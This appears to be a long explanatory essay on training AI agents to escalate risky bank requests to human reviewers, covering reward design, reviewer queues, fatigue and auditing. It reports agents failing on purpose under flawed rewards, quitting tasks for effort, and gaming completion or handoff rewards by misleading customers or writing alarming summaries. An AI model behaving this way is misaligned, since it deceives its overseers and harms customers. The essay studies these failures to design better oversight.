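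Meeting the first condition doesn't guarantee a collapse. In the mathematics test by Mohamadi and colleagues, a penalty of 10 set the threshold at 91%, and a model that answered every problem was right only 88% of the time. The model trained with that penalty still answered about two-thirds of the problems.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, can also change the confidence threshold for answering. The model attempts each question several times, and GRPO normalises each attempt's reward by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model abstains in 15 of 16 attempts and answers once, with a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer. The answer's normalised score is +3.9 if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Training then gives right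 and wrong answers equal weight, so the threshold falls from 82% to 50%.

This happens when the model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer. Che and colleagues note that two published successes with three-way rewards used a penalty of 1, for which the intended threshold is 50% anyway. Leaving out the division preserves the penalty, but the 1.5-billion-parameter runs without the division still collapsed.

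### Training the estimate and setting the threshold later

As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model has to answer every question and report its confidence, *c*, and the reward depends on both. The company applies a threshold to *c* only when the agent goes into service. Since the model can't refuse during training, it can't learn to refuse everything.

The reward for the report has to make honesty pay, and the Brier score does this. If the model is right with probability *p*, it loses (1 − *c*)² when right and *c*² when wrong. Its average loss is:

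p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when *c* equals *p*. A model with an 80% chance of being right loses 0.16 on average by reporting 80%, 0.20 by reporting 100% and 0.25 by reporting 50%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if an honest report always does best. The absolute difference between report and outcome is not strictly proper, because the same model would lose 0.32 on average by honestly reporting 80% and only 0.20 by reporting 100%.

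Used alone, though, a proper scoring rule gives the model a reason to fail on purpose. If the model has a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt loses 0.21 on average, while writing nonsense and reporting 0% confidence loses nothing. The reward therefore needs a bonus for correct answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how large the bonus has to be. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on questions about a set of documents, some of which the researchers had removed.

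| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Bonus and Brier score, equal weights | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Bonus, with the Brier score counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the Brier score counts twice, an honest attempt earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, which is negative whenever the chance of success is below 50%. The model therefore gains by failing on those questions, and its accuracy fell by the largest proportion on hard questions. The same reward pushed accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed it on another, so a company can't assume from one good test that a flawed reward is safe. Tan and colleagues prove that giving the bonus for correct answers and the Brier score equal weight is enough to remove the incentive to fail. Che and colleagues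 recommend giving the bonus more weight, which keeps a clear incentive to improve even on questions that the model has almost no chance of getting right.

In the trivia experiments by Che and colleagues, training the confidence report raised the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model would answer 98% of questions, and its accuracy was 94%. The researchers used a probe to read confidence from the model's activations, so the results don't show that a model would learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

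The Brier score barely penalizes small errors in reported risk, even though they can be expensive in fraud cases. If the true risk is 2% and the agent reports 0.5%, the error adds only 0.0002 to its average loss but costs the bank $16.24 at the earlier prices. Tan and colleagues show how to build other safe rewards by averaging the three-way reward over many thresholds, with any positive weights the developer chooses. The Brier score with an equal bonus is one such average, in which a threshold of 99% gets only a hundredth of the weight of a threshold near zero. A bank could put more weight on the thresholds it uses, but this may make training harder. With equal weight on every threshold, the 3-billion-parameter model was right on only 33% of the easy problems in one mathematics set, compared with 51% under the Brier version.

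Mohamadi and colleagues also found evidence against separating the confidence estimate from the decision, using a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. They trained one version of the model for each penalty and compared these with another version trained to report its confidence, to which they then applied the threshold matching each penalty.

| Penalty (threshold) | Trained for the penalty: right / wrong / abstained | Trained to report confidence: right / wrong / abstained |
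|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 88.5% / 11.4% / 0.1% | 88.7% / 11.3% / 0% |
| 1 (50%) | 87.6% / 6.3% / 6.1% | 87.3% / 7.4% / 5.3% |
| 2 (67%) | 85.8% / 6.1% / 8.2% | 80.9% / 5.8% / 13.2% |
| 5 (83%) | 81.8% / 5.2% / 13.0% | 80.9% / 5.8% / 13.3% |
| 10 (91%) | 62.9% / 2.8% / 34.4% | 42.7% / 2.6% / 54.7% |

At the highest penalty, the directly trained model made about as many mistakes as the other model but solved 20 percentage points more of the problems. The other model reported confidence below the 91% threshold for many correct answers, so those answers were discarded. Direct training may therefore suit a service in which every mistake does about the same harm. Where the harm varies from request to request, as in banking, a confidence report is more practical because the bank can change the threshold without retraining the model.

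The confidence report still needs recalibrating for each kind of work. Moon calibrated a confidence signal on one set of trivia questions and used it on another with a 75% threshold. This method did worse than just telling the models they could abstain.

### Rewarding useful abstentions

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model already tries. On open-ended mathematics problems, the smaller model tested by Jha and colleagues said "I don't know" in 0.03% of cases before reinforcement learning and never afterwards. When the researchers first used supervised fine-tuning, with "I don't know" as the target answer for a random 30% of the examples, the model abstained on 39% of problems after reinforcement learning. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but its correct answers also fell, from 46% to 35%. An agent that never calls its escalation tool may also need supervised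 fine-tuning first, preferably with examples that specialists have chosen instead of random ones.

Other researchers penalise needless refusals. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on answerable and unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for refusing answerable questions, it refused 36.2% of them. A penalty of 1 cut this to 20.4%, but correct refusals of unanswerable questions also fell, from 82.4% to 68.1%. The reward for a correct refusal was 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model also identified the missing information. A bank could similarly reward an agent for telling the reviewer which fact would settle the case.

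*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) bases the reward on agreement among the model's own answers. The model answers each question ten times and states whether it is "sure" or "unsure". It is rewarded for "sure" when at least five answers agree in meaning, and for "unsure" when fewer do. A separate reward for accuracy discourages it from repeating the same wrong answer. On a trivia set it hadn't trained on, the Qwen model scored 81 out of 100 on a combined measure of keeping good answers and withholding bad ones. The best alternative scored 72. On questions like those in training, supervised fine-tuning did better.

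### From quiz answers to customers' requests

Escalating a request at a bank has drawbacks but may also lead to the right decision, unlike abstaining in a quiz, which earns zero. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward for abstaining to the value of the fallback, such as a human expert. The model stops working on a problem when its expected reward from continuing falls below that value. On olympiad mathematics, a small model that was normally right 16% of the time was allowed to finish only a tenth of its attempts, and it was right on 64% of those, compared with 34% under other stopping rules.

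For the running case, the bank can write the earlier prices directly into the reward:

| | Customer is genuine | Customer is a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | $0 | −$2,000 |
| Agent escalates | −$20 | −$208 |

The −$208 is the $8 cost of the review plus the expected loss from a 10% chance that the reviewer misses the fraud. An agent that maximises this reward will escalate when the risk of fraud is above 1.1%, as long as the training method preserves the differences between these amounts. GRPO wouldn't preserve them, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of attempts at the same past request. The customer is a thief in every attempt or in none, so each group contains only two possible rewards. Dividing by their standard deviation gives the $20 difference for an honest customer the same weight as the $1,792 difference for a thief, so the agent would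 learn to escalate only when fraud was more likely than not.

The bank also learns some of these outcomes late and others never. If victims have reported only 80% of frauds by the time training starts, the rest count as successes. A group of requests with a true risk of 1.3% will then seem to have one of 1.04%, and the agent will learn to act on them. Customer ratings arrive sooner, but the Taobao experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that they partly reflect the agent's communication style, which makes them a poor reward for solving problems.

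The agent also can't practise on live customers when a mistake could send money to a thief, so it has to train in a simulator or on records of past cases. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, used 4,270 past conversations, with copies of the customer data from the time, to train an agent that now answers customers' questions about a referral programme. During training, the agent could answer, ask for clarification, hand over to a person or end the conversation. Its tools could look things up but not change anything.

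To set the reward, the researchers checked the agent's claims against the evidence it had retrieved, and gave credit for covering any of the human operator's claims that the records available to it supported. They couldn't simply reward the agent for matching the operators' replies, because about a quarter of the factual claims in those replies lacked full support in these records. They also penalised breaches of the service rules and limited the reward for unsuitable handoffs.

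In an eight-day randomised trial, the trained agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a person, compared with 63.3% for the older scripted bot. Closing a conversation doesn't prove that the agent solved the problem, so the company also tracked repeat contacts within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Experts found critical errors in 0.7% of the agent's conversations they reviewed, below the company's limit of 5%.

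This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work in live customer service, but weaker evidence about escalation, because the researchers didn't assign handoffs a value in the reward or measure whether the agent handed over the right cases. A wrong answer about a referral bonus also does much less harm than the theft of $2,000.

### Escalating to avoid work, and avoiding escalation to look good

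An agent may learn to hand over cases simply because they take effort. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 of their models' abstentions on logic puzzles. In 59% of them, the model gave reasons such as "this is taking too long", while in 14% it described reaching a dead end. On one puzzle, the model trained without a penalty was always right, but the model trained with a penalty of 10 gave up 72% of the time. In one attempt, the penalized model followed the same reasoning as the other model but stopped just before the solution. The written reasons may not be why the models abstained, but a bank would have reason to be suspicious if its agent escalated long conversations more often than risky ones.

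Customers can also end up with the extra work. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) found that an agent under ordinary training in a simulated telecoms service came to rely on repairs on the customer's side instead of using its own tools. Giving more credit to useful tool calls raised its average reward from 0.20 to 0.50. A bank's agent could similarly learn to ask customers for documents it could have looked up.

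The opposite problem arises if the bank rewards its agent for the share of cases it completes alone. The agent can raise that score by talking customers out of seeing a person, or by marking a problem as solved when the customer has given up. Penalizing the agent for repeat contacts and reported fraud weakens this incentive, but only for harm that the bank eventually discovers.

Rewarding the agent when reviewers agree that a handoff was necessary creates another loophole. The agent writes the summary that the reviewer reads first, so it can earn more reward by making an ordinary case sound alarming. The bank can close this loophole by having a second reviewer, who doesn't see the summary, use the customer's messages and the bank's records to judge whether the handoff was necessary.

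## How reviewer workload changes the best escalation rate

On a busy afternoon, each further escalation makes other customers wait longer, and a reviewer may examine the ninetieth case less carefully than the tenth. The prices so far leave out both effects, because we calculated them with a review cost of $8 and a 10% rate of missed frauds regardless of workload.

### Waiting times near full capacity

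Suppose the bank receives 1,000 requests an hour and has ten reviewers, who take 12 minutes per case on average. Together they can finish 50 cases an hour, so an escalation rate of 5% would occupy them completely. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling AI agents, models escalations with a standard queueing formula. It assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average. If λ cases arrive each hour and each of *c* reviewers can finish μ an hour, the average wait is:

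W = P / (cμ − λ)

*P* is the probability that every reviewer is busy when a case arrives. The denominator is the team's spare capacity, which falls from five cases an hour when 45 arrive to one when 49 arrive.

| Escalation rate | Cases per hour | Average wait | Waiting that one more case adds for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 40 | 2.5 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 4.5% | 45 | 8 minutes | 1.7 hours |
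| 4.75% | 47.5 | 20 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| 4.9% | 49 | 56 minutes | 49 hours |

Raising the escalation rate from 4.5% to 4.9% multiplies the wait by seven. At 5%, the queue tends to grow without limit. These are long-run averages, so a rush that ends after an hour adds less delay.

The last column comes from differentiating the total waiting time, λW, with respect to λ and subtracting the new case's own wait. It rises steeply because a team with little spare capacity takes a long time to catch up after an extra case, and every case that arrives in the meantime waits longer.

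### The price of a reviewer's minute

The shadow price of a scarce resource is the value of having one more unit of it. Suppose each hour a case waits in the queue costs $10 on average. When 45 cases arrive each hour, one more case adds a total of 1.7 hours to the other cases' waits, which costs about $17. The extra case takes 12 minutes to review, so the shadow price of a reviewer's time is about $1.45 a minute, on top of the 67 cents a minute the bank pays in wages.

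Let *s* be the cost that one more case imposes on others. For the $2,000 payment in the running case, escalating now costs 20 + 188*q* + *s*, and acting still costs 2,000*q*. The threshold becomes:

q* = (20 + s) / 1,812

In a quiet hour, *s* is close to zero and the threshold is 1.1%. The threshold rises to 2.1% at 45 cases an hour and to 5.3% at 47.5.

The price determines the threshold, but the threshold also affects the price, because a higher threshold means fewer escalations and a shorter queue. The bank has found the best rate when a threshold produces a queue whose price leads back to the same threshold. For example, if that threshold is 2.1% and 45 of the hour's 1,000 requests carry a higher risk, the best rate for that hour is 4.5%. Escalating more would cost other customers more than the extra reviews would save.

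At the same price and 45 cases an hour, the threshold for a $20,000 payment is only 0.2%, so large payments still reach a reviewer. The threshold is about 4.2% for a $2,000 payment that needs a 30-minute investigation.

Saketos and colleagues derive a similar rule for a system that decides one question at a time. It should send a question to an expert only if the expected loss from the model's error exceeds the expert's fee plus the penalty for the extra waiting the question will cause. In their tests, an error counted as a loss of 1 and the expert's fee as 0.25, so without a queue the system would send the expert any question the model had less than a 75% chance of answering correctly. With a slow expert and a small penalty for waiting, that threshold fell to at most 69%, and it fell further as the queue filled. Accounting for the queue brought no benefit when the expert could clear each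 question before the next arrived.

### A fixed quota on a bad day

A bank could protect its reviewers more simply by letting the agent escalate only the 500 riskiest requests each day. This might work well on most days, but it can be expensive when an unusually large number of requests are risky. Suppose criminals obtain a batch of stolen passwords, and 800 requests in one day each carry a 10% risk of fraud. The agent escalates 500 and acts on the other 300, so about 30 thieves take about $60,000 in total. Reviewing those 300 requests would have cost about $11,600, including losses from frauds the reviewers missed.

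If the team's hours are fixed, a shadow price selects the same 500 cases as the quota, but the bank also learns what more capacity is worth. On the bad day, each extra review would save about $161, or $13 per minute of a reviewer's time. At that price, the bank should pay overtime, borrow staff from other teams or hold the payments until morning. A manager who sees only the quota can't tell the two days apart, because both have 500 escalations. Criminals can also cause a bad day like this deliberately.

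The model by Saketos and colleagues has a similar weakness. Its queue holds eight questions, and when the queue is full, the system has to answer the next question itself, however doubtful its answer is.

Besanson proposes a different default, in which the system refuses an action if no reviewer can decide before it becomes irreversible. In one example, a manager has ten minutes to decide on a purchase order of €50,000 or more, after which the system refuses it. Approving it automatically would remove human oversight when reviewers were busiest. For a bank, however, automatically refusing a payment can be worse than making it. If wrongly refusing an honest customer costs $500, as assumed earlier, refusing a payment with a 10% risk costs $450 on average, while making it costs $200. Refusal is cheaper only when the risk exceeds 20%. Holding the payment overnight will often be better than either,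 if the bank has the grounds for suspicion that the law requires.

### Tiredness and habit

Workload can also change how many frauds a review catches, although the evidence on tiredness is mixed. *Fatigue in radiology* describes ten trainee radiologists working shifts of more than ten hours. Their first readings differed in major ways from the final ones in 2% of reports from the last two hours of a shift, compared with 1% earlier. In a separate analysis of 2.9 million examinations, longer shifts and heavier workloads were each associated with more major discrepancies.

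But the largest study of time spent on a task found no such decline. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) covered 360 specialists who examined mammograms from 1.07 million women in England. They detected cancer about as often after 200 women in a row as at the start. They also worked faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. However, they chose their own pace and breaks, which a fraud reviewer with customers waiting may not be able to do. Long shifts and time pressure may therefore matter more than the number of cases since the last break.

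Reviewers can also fall into a habit of approving. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of experience than in their first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the study didn't measure code quality, and the AI agents may have improved enough to deserve more approvals.

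People also approve bad actions before they have had time to form a habit. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those in the human-in-the-loop group approved 40.3% of the prompts for actions that exceeded the agent's authority. In real use, some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with coding agents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Requiring approval can mean hundreds of prompts in a session.

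### Trusting the summary and missing rare frauds

A hurried reviewer may accept the agent's view of a case, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

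| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A bank that relies on senior reviewers to correct its agent would still have this problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree with an AI system more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. The handover note described earlier could therefore show the evidence first and reveal the agent's suggested decision only after the reviewer has recorded their own.

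People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attributed most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

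Because of this, escalating more requests could let more fraud through, even if reviewers never tire. When Agent A in the earlier example escalates 500 requests, 16% of them come from thieves. If it escalated all 10,000, only 1% would. Suppose reviewers then missed 40% of frauds instead of 10%. They would stop 60 of the 100 thieves, fewer than the 72 they stop when Agent A selects the cases. The fourfold increase in misses comes from laboratory research, where the change in frequency was larger and the task was visual, so the bank would have to measure how often its own reviewers miss fraud.

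### Fatigue-aware learning to defer

The deferral methods described earlier mostly treat a reviewer's accuracy as fixed during a shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON that lets accuracy depend on *n*, the number of cases the person has already handled. Their performance curve has two parts:

- **Warm-up:** accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / n_peak)²
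- **Decline:** accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid)))

Here n_peak is the case at which accuracy peaks, n_mid is the midpoint of the decline, and *k* sets how steep it is. With one of the paper's sets of values, a reviewer in a 200-case session starts at 90% accuracy and reaches 100% after ten cases. Accuracy then falls to 85% by case 75 and 72% by case 100, and levels off at 70%.

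FALCON's deferral policy is a neural network that takes the current case and *n* as inputs. It sends the case to the AI classifier or the reviewer, and earns a reward if the final decision is right. Only cases sent to the reviewer increase *n*, so reinforcement learning can teach the network to save the reviewer's attention for later cases. The developer also sets limits on the share of cases that go to the reviewer. If the share exceeds the upper limit during training, the penalty for deferring, which acts as a learned shadow price, rises until the share falls back to the limit.

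In tests on classifying photographs into 100 categories, FALCON's lead in accuracy over the best alternative method grew as reviewers tired faster. It was 0.8 percentage points with reviewers who hardly tired, 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue. These figures are based on accuracy averaged over different divisions of work between the AI and the human, and each method had trained on the fatigue pattern used in the test.

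All the reviewers were simulated, and FALCON was trained on the same family of curves that generated their errors. Another test used a decline measured in real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but applied it to simulated decisions about images of colon tissue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no such decline in their much larger study. FALCON also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that reviewers don't recover during a session.

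If reviewers do tire, the bank can add the resulting loss to *s*. Suppose one more case raises the miss rate on a reviewer's remaining 50 cases by 0.1 percentage points. If 16% of those cases are $2,000 frauds, the expected extra loss is $16, which raises the threshold from 1.1% to 2.0%. This loss shrinks towards the end of the shift because fewer cases remain.

### A simulated reviewer who tires after 50 cases

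Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how large such an effect could be, using 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. A guard program gave each action a risk score and escalated those above a threshold.

The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set capacity, after which its reliability fell by two percentage points per additional case to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the best escalation rate was 72%. At that rate, 22% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the guard escalated everything. With a capacity of ten, 56% of dangerous actions got through at the best rate and 69% with full escalation.

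Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and states that the harm from escalating too much follows directly from that assumption. The exact rates also depend on a weak guard and a small, deliberately difficult set of actions, so a bank shouldn't copy the 72%.

The best rate sends 90 cases to a reviewer who can handle 50 well, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, while the guard catches none of those it allows. In this model, an escalation does harm only by making the reviewer less reliable on later cases. If the reviewer could take the riskiest cases first, the extra low-risk cases would come last and couldn't cause more misses among the riskiest ones.

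### Whether the argument applies to bank fraud

Turan excludes bank fraud from the argument because a bank eventually learns whether a payment was fraudulent. It can then compare the agent's and the reviewer's judgments with the outcome and use whichever predicts better. Coding actions are different because people disagree about which ones are too risky. Three language-model personas that labelled Turan's 125 actions reached only moderate agreement.

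The exclusion is too broad. A victim's report that arrives three weeks later doesn't help a tired reviewer judge the case or shorten the queue. The better predictor can also change during the day. If a reviewer catches 90% of frauds in the morning and 60% in the evening, a bank that used the daily average of 75% would be wrong about both periods and would route the same case the same way in each. When a payment is blocked, the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

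A bank that learns which cases were fraud can replace the assumed fatigue curve with a measured one. It can randomly assign cases to different points in the shift and compare the share of frauds missed early and late. To reliably detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 15%, it would need about 1,400 fraud cases. If 80 thieves a day reach the reviewers, as with Agent A, collecting those cases would take about 17 days, plus the time victims need to report the thefts.

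### Ways to reduce the load

Near full capacity, small changes have large effects. The table starts from the busiest row of the queue example.

| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None (49 cases an hour, ten reviewers) | 56 minutes |
| Escalate 45 cases an hour instead of 49 | 8 minutes |
| Cut the average review from 12 minutes to 11 | 7 minutes |
| Add an eleventh reviewer | 6 minutes |

Adding an eleventh reviewer costs $40 an hour and saves about $400 an hour in waiting. At 40 cases an hour, the same person would save only about $10, so the bank needs flexible shifts more than a permanently larger team. Hiring may not keep up with the workload for long, though. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which considers work such as patent examination and court filings, points out that hiring increases capacity at best linearly, while the load on reviewers can grow at a compound rate.

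Grouping similar cases into batches might save the one minute in the table, because a reviewer who handles several new-payee cases in a row can keep the same records and rules in mind. Early cases would have to wait for the batch to fill, so batching suits payments on hold better than live chats. After a long run of similar honest cases, the reviewer might also start approving them out of habit.

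*Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (Ata and Kaşıkaralar, 2026) describes a classic rule for ordering a queue, which multiplies the cost of an hour's wait by the number of such cases a worker can finish in an hour. A held payroll that costs $100 an hour to delay and takes 30 minutes to review scores 200. A rent payment that costs $10 an hour to delay and takes six minutes scores 100, so the payroll goes first. The rule minimises the cost of waiting, not missed fraud, and low-scoring cases can wait a very long time on a busy day. If reviewers tire, the bank should also give them high-risk cases while they are fresh.

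**Tiers of reviewers.** Junior staff can clear simple cases and pass the rest to specialists. If the junior review takes five minutes and the specialist's full review still takes 12, this arrangement reduces total staff time only when juniors settle more than 42% of cases. Customers whose cases go to a specialist also wait twice. In the US bank call-centre data used by Ata and Kaşıkaralar, only 2.6% of contacts needed a second employee. But they cite another study of one type of call at a similar bank, where individual employees' transfer rates ranged from 3.8% to 36.9%.

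Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting mammogram readers choose how long their sessions last, because forced breaks would lead to more false alarms when readers resumed. They also describe an airport study in which screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and could take breaks when they wanted found as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes. The evidence from radiology supports limits on shift length and total volume more strongly than a mandatory break every half hour.

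**Known test cases.** Airport scanners project images of fictitious weapons into real luggage and, when a screener detects one, reveal that it was fake. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. In one block, the students saw 50 extra displays with feedback, either spread throughout or grouped in the middle. The students found significantly more of the real targets in that block, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit went mainly to the kind that appeared more often in the extra displays. A bank that inserts only old account takeovers into its review queue may therefore do little to help reviewers spot coached scams.

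Test cases also take reviewers' time. At the experiment's ratio of one test to five real cases, a team with 40 real cases an hour would have 48 cases to review, and the average wait would rise from 2.5 minutes to 26 if tests took as long to review as real cases. The bank could insert tests less often and pause them when the queue grows, although reviewers would then lose the benefit of the tests at the busiest times.

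## Measuring escalation quality in live service

The figures a bank can most easily collect from a live agent can't show whether it escalates the right cases. Agents A and B both had an escalation rate of 5%, but A caught 80 of 100 thieves and B caught 5. If the bank measures success by the share of chats closed without a person, a theft counts as a success, because the thief gets the payment and leaves. Customer ratings can also mislead, because a thief has no reason to complain, while an honest customer may resent a justified check. In the Taobao experiment, ratings fell even among customers who were no more likely to come back with the same problem.

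Social media companies had the same problem with hate speech. Of the hate speech that Facebook was removing by 2021, automated systems found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when the company began publishing the figure. But Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this rate leaves out the hate speech it missed, so the company treats prevalence, a measure of the hate speech that people see, as its most important figure.

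Complaints are a poor substitute for direct measurement. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found that the measured prevalence of rule-breaking content on the image-sharing site Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

An accurate figure can also mislead if it has the wrong denominator. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that the payment company's fraud system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and that about 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments wrongly blocked. Even if the system caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

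### Four outcomes, weighted by loss

A better measure starts by sorting cases according to what the agent did and what it should have done, given what it could have known at the time:

| | A reviewer was needed | No reviewer was needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent escalated** | Rightly escalated | Wrongly escalated (over-escalation) |
| **Agent handled the case** | Wrongly handled (under-escalation) | Rightly handled |

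The first column gives the agent's recall, and the first row gives its precision. The bank should also track the share of handled cases that were wrongly handled, because an audit of handled cases estimates that share.

Counting cases treats every mistake as equally bad. To weight them, the bank can calculate the avoidable cost of each mistake, which is the expected cost of what the agent did minus the expected cost of the better choice. At the earlier prices:

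| Request | Agent's mistake | Avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|
| $50 with a 0.5% risk of fraud | Escalates | $20 |
| $2,000 with a 5% risk | Acts | $71 |
| $20,000 with a 5% risk | Acts | $881 |

An agent that makes 40 mistakes of the first kind costs the bank less than an agent that makes one of the last kind, but would rank far lower on a simple error count.

### Outcomes that the bank never sees

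To fill in either table, the bank needs to know which requests came from thieves, but its own decisions often prevent it from finding out. Researchers use the term selective labels for data in which the true outcome is known only for cases that someone treated in a certain way. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the same problem has long been known in medicine as verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who look ill, they can't tell from the results how many ill patients they sent home untested.

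A bank can fail to learn the outcome of a request in three ways. For example, if it blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the customer was a thief.

If the agent makes the payment, a fraud may surface weeks later or never. Suppose a third of victims report within two weeks and 80% within 60 days. If the true fraud rate among handled requests is a steady 0.21%, the latest fortnight will show 0.07% and older months about 0.17%. A manager who compares the two will see an apparent improvement, even though the fraud rate hasn't changed. The bank can avoid this by comparing groups of cases at the same age, for example by counting the frauds reported within 14 days of each request in January and in February. It has to wait for final figures. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk on fraud detection at Stripe, describes leaving a 60-day gap before using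 payments to train or test a model.

The third gap comes from treating past decisions as correct. *Argo-Bench* (2026) includes a simulated business in which some couriers steal orders. In the first half of the year, the company's risk engine had warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, of whom 199 were thieves. But 254 of the 456 it left active were thieves too. GPT-6 Astra, whose instructions recommended using this history as labels, built a model that scored an AUROC of 0.93 against those labels. The score measured how well the model reproduced the old decisions, which had missed more than half of the thieves among the warned couriers.

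The bank can make some comparisons despite these gaps. Leitão and colleagues point out that it can compare two policies by the share of all cases each one stops and the share that are frauds it lets through. Agents A and B escalate the same share, but A lets through far fewer frauds, and the bank can see this without knowing whether any escalated case was fraudulent. Late and missing reports lower the measured fraud share for both agents, but the ranking holds if victims report at the same rate under both.

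### What a clean audit rules out

Victims can report only the frauds they notice. In a random audit, people review cases drawn by chance, regardless of what the agent decided, so they can find unreported frauds among the cases the agent handled.

Suppose the agent handled 100,000 requests last month, and the bank audits 1,000 of them and finds no fraud. If the true fraud rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the audit rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. There could still be about 300 missed frauds, or $600,000 at $2,000 each. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* clean cases.

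The audit would almost certainly find fraud among Agent B's handled cases. Fraud makes up 1% of them, so the chance of finding none is less than 1 in 20,000. Agent A is harder to judge. It misses about 210 frauds in every 100,000 requests it handles, a rate of 0.21%, yet one audit in eight would find none. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the bank would need to review 3,000 cases and find no fraud, which would take 600 hours at 12 minutes per case.

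These limits also assume that the auditors recognise every fraud they see. If they miss 10%, the upper limit rises from 300 frauds to about 330. If they miss 90%, as the reviewers in the earlier example did with coached scams, the limit is about 3,000 even when the audit finds no fraud. Auditors therefore need better evidence than was available for the first decision. For example, they could call the phone number that was on file before any change, or wait two months to see whether anyone reports fraud.

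### Auditing more cases near the threshold

Most handled requests are very safe, so a purely random audit spends most of its hours on them. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 requests had an estimated risk just below the threshold, and 180 of these were frauds. The other 80,000 contained only 10. The bank can review the same number of cases but take most of them from the riskier group:

| | 1,000 at random | 700 near the threshold, 300 elsewhere |
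|---|---|---|
| Frauds that the audit will find on average | 2 | 6 |
| Typical error (standard error) in the estimate of 190 frauds | 138 | 88 |

A random audit would need about 2,400 reviews to match the second column.

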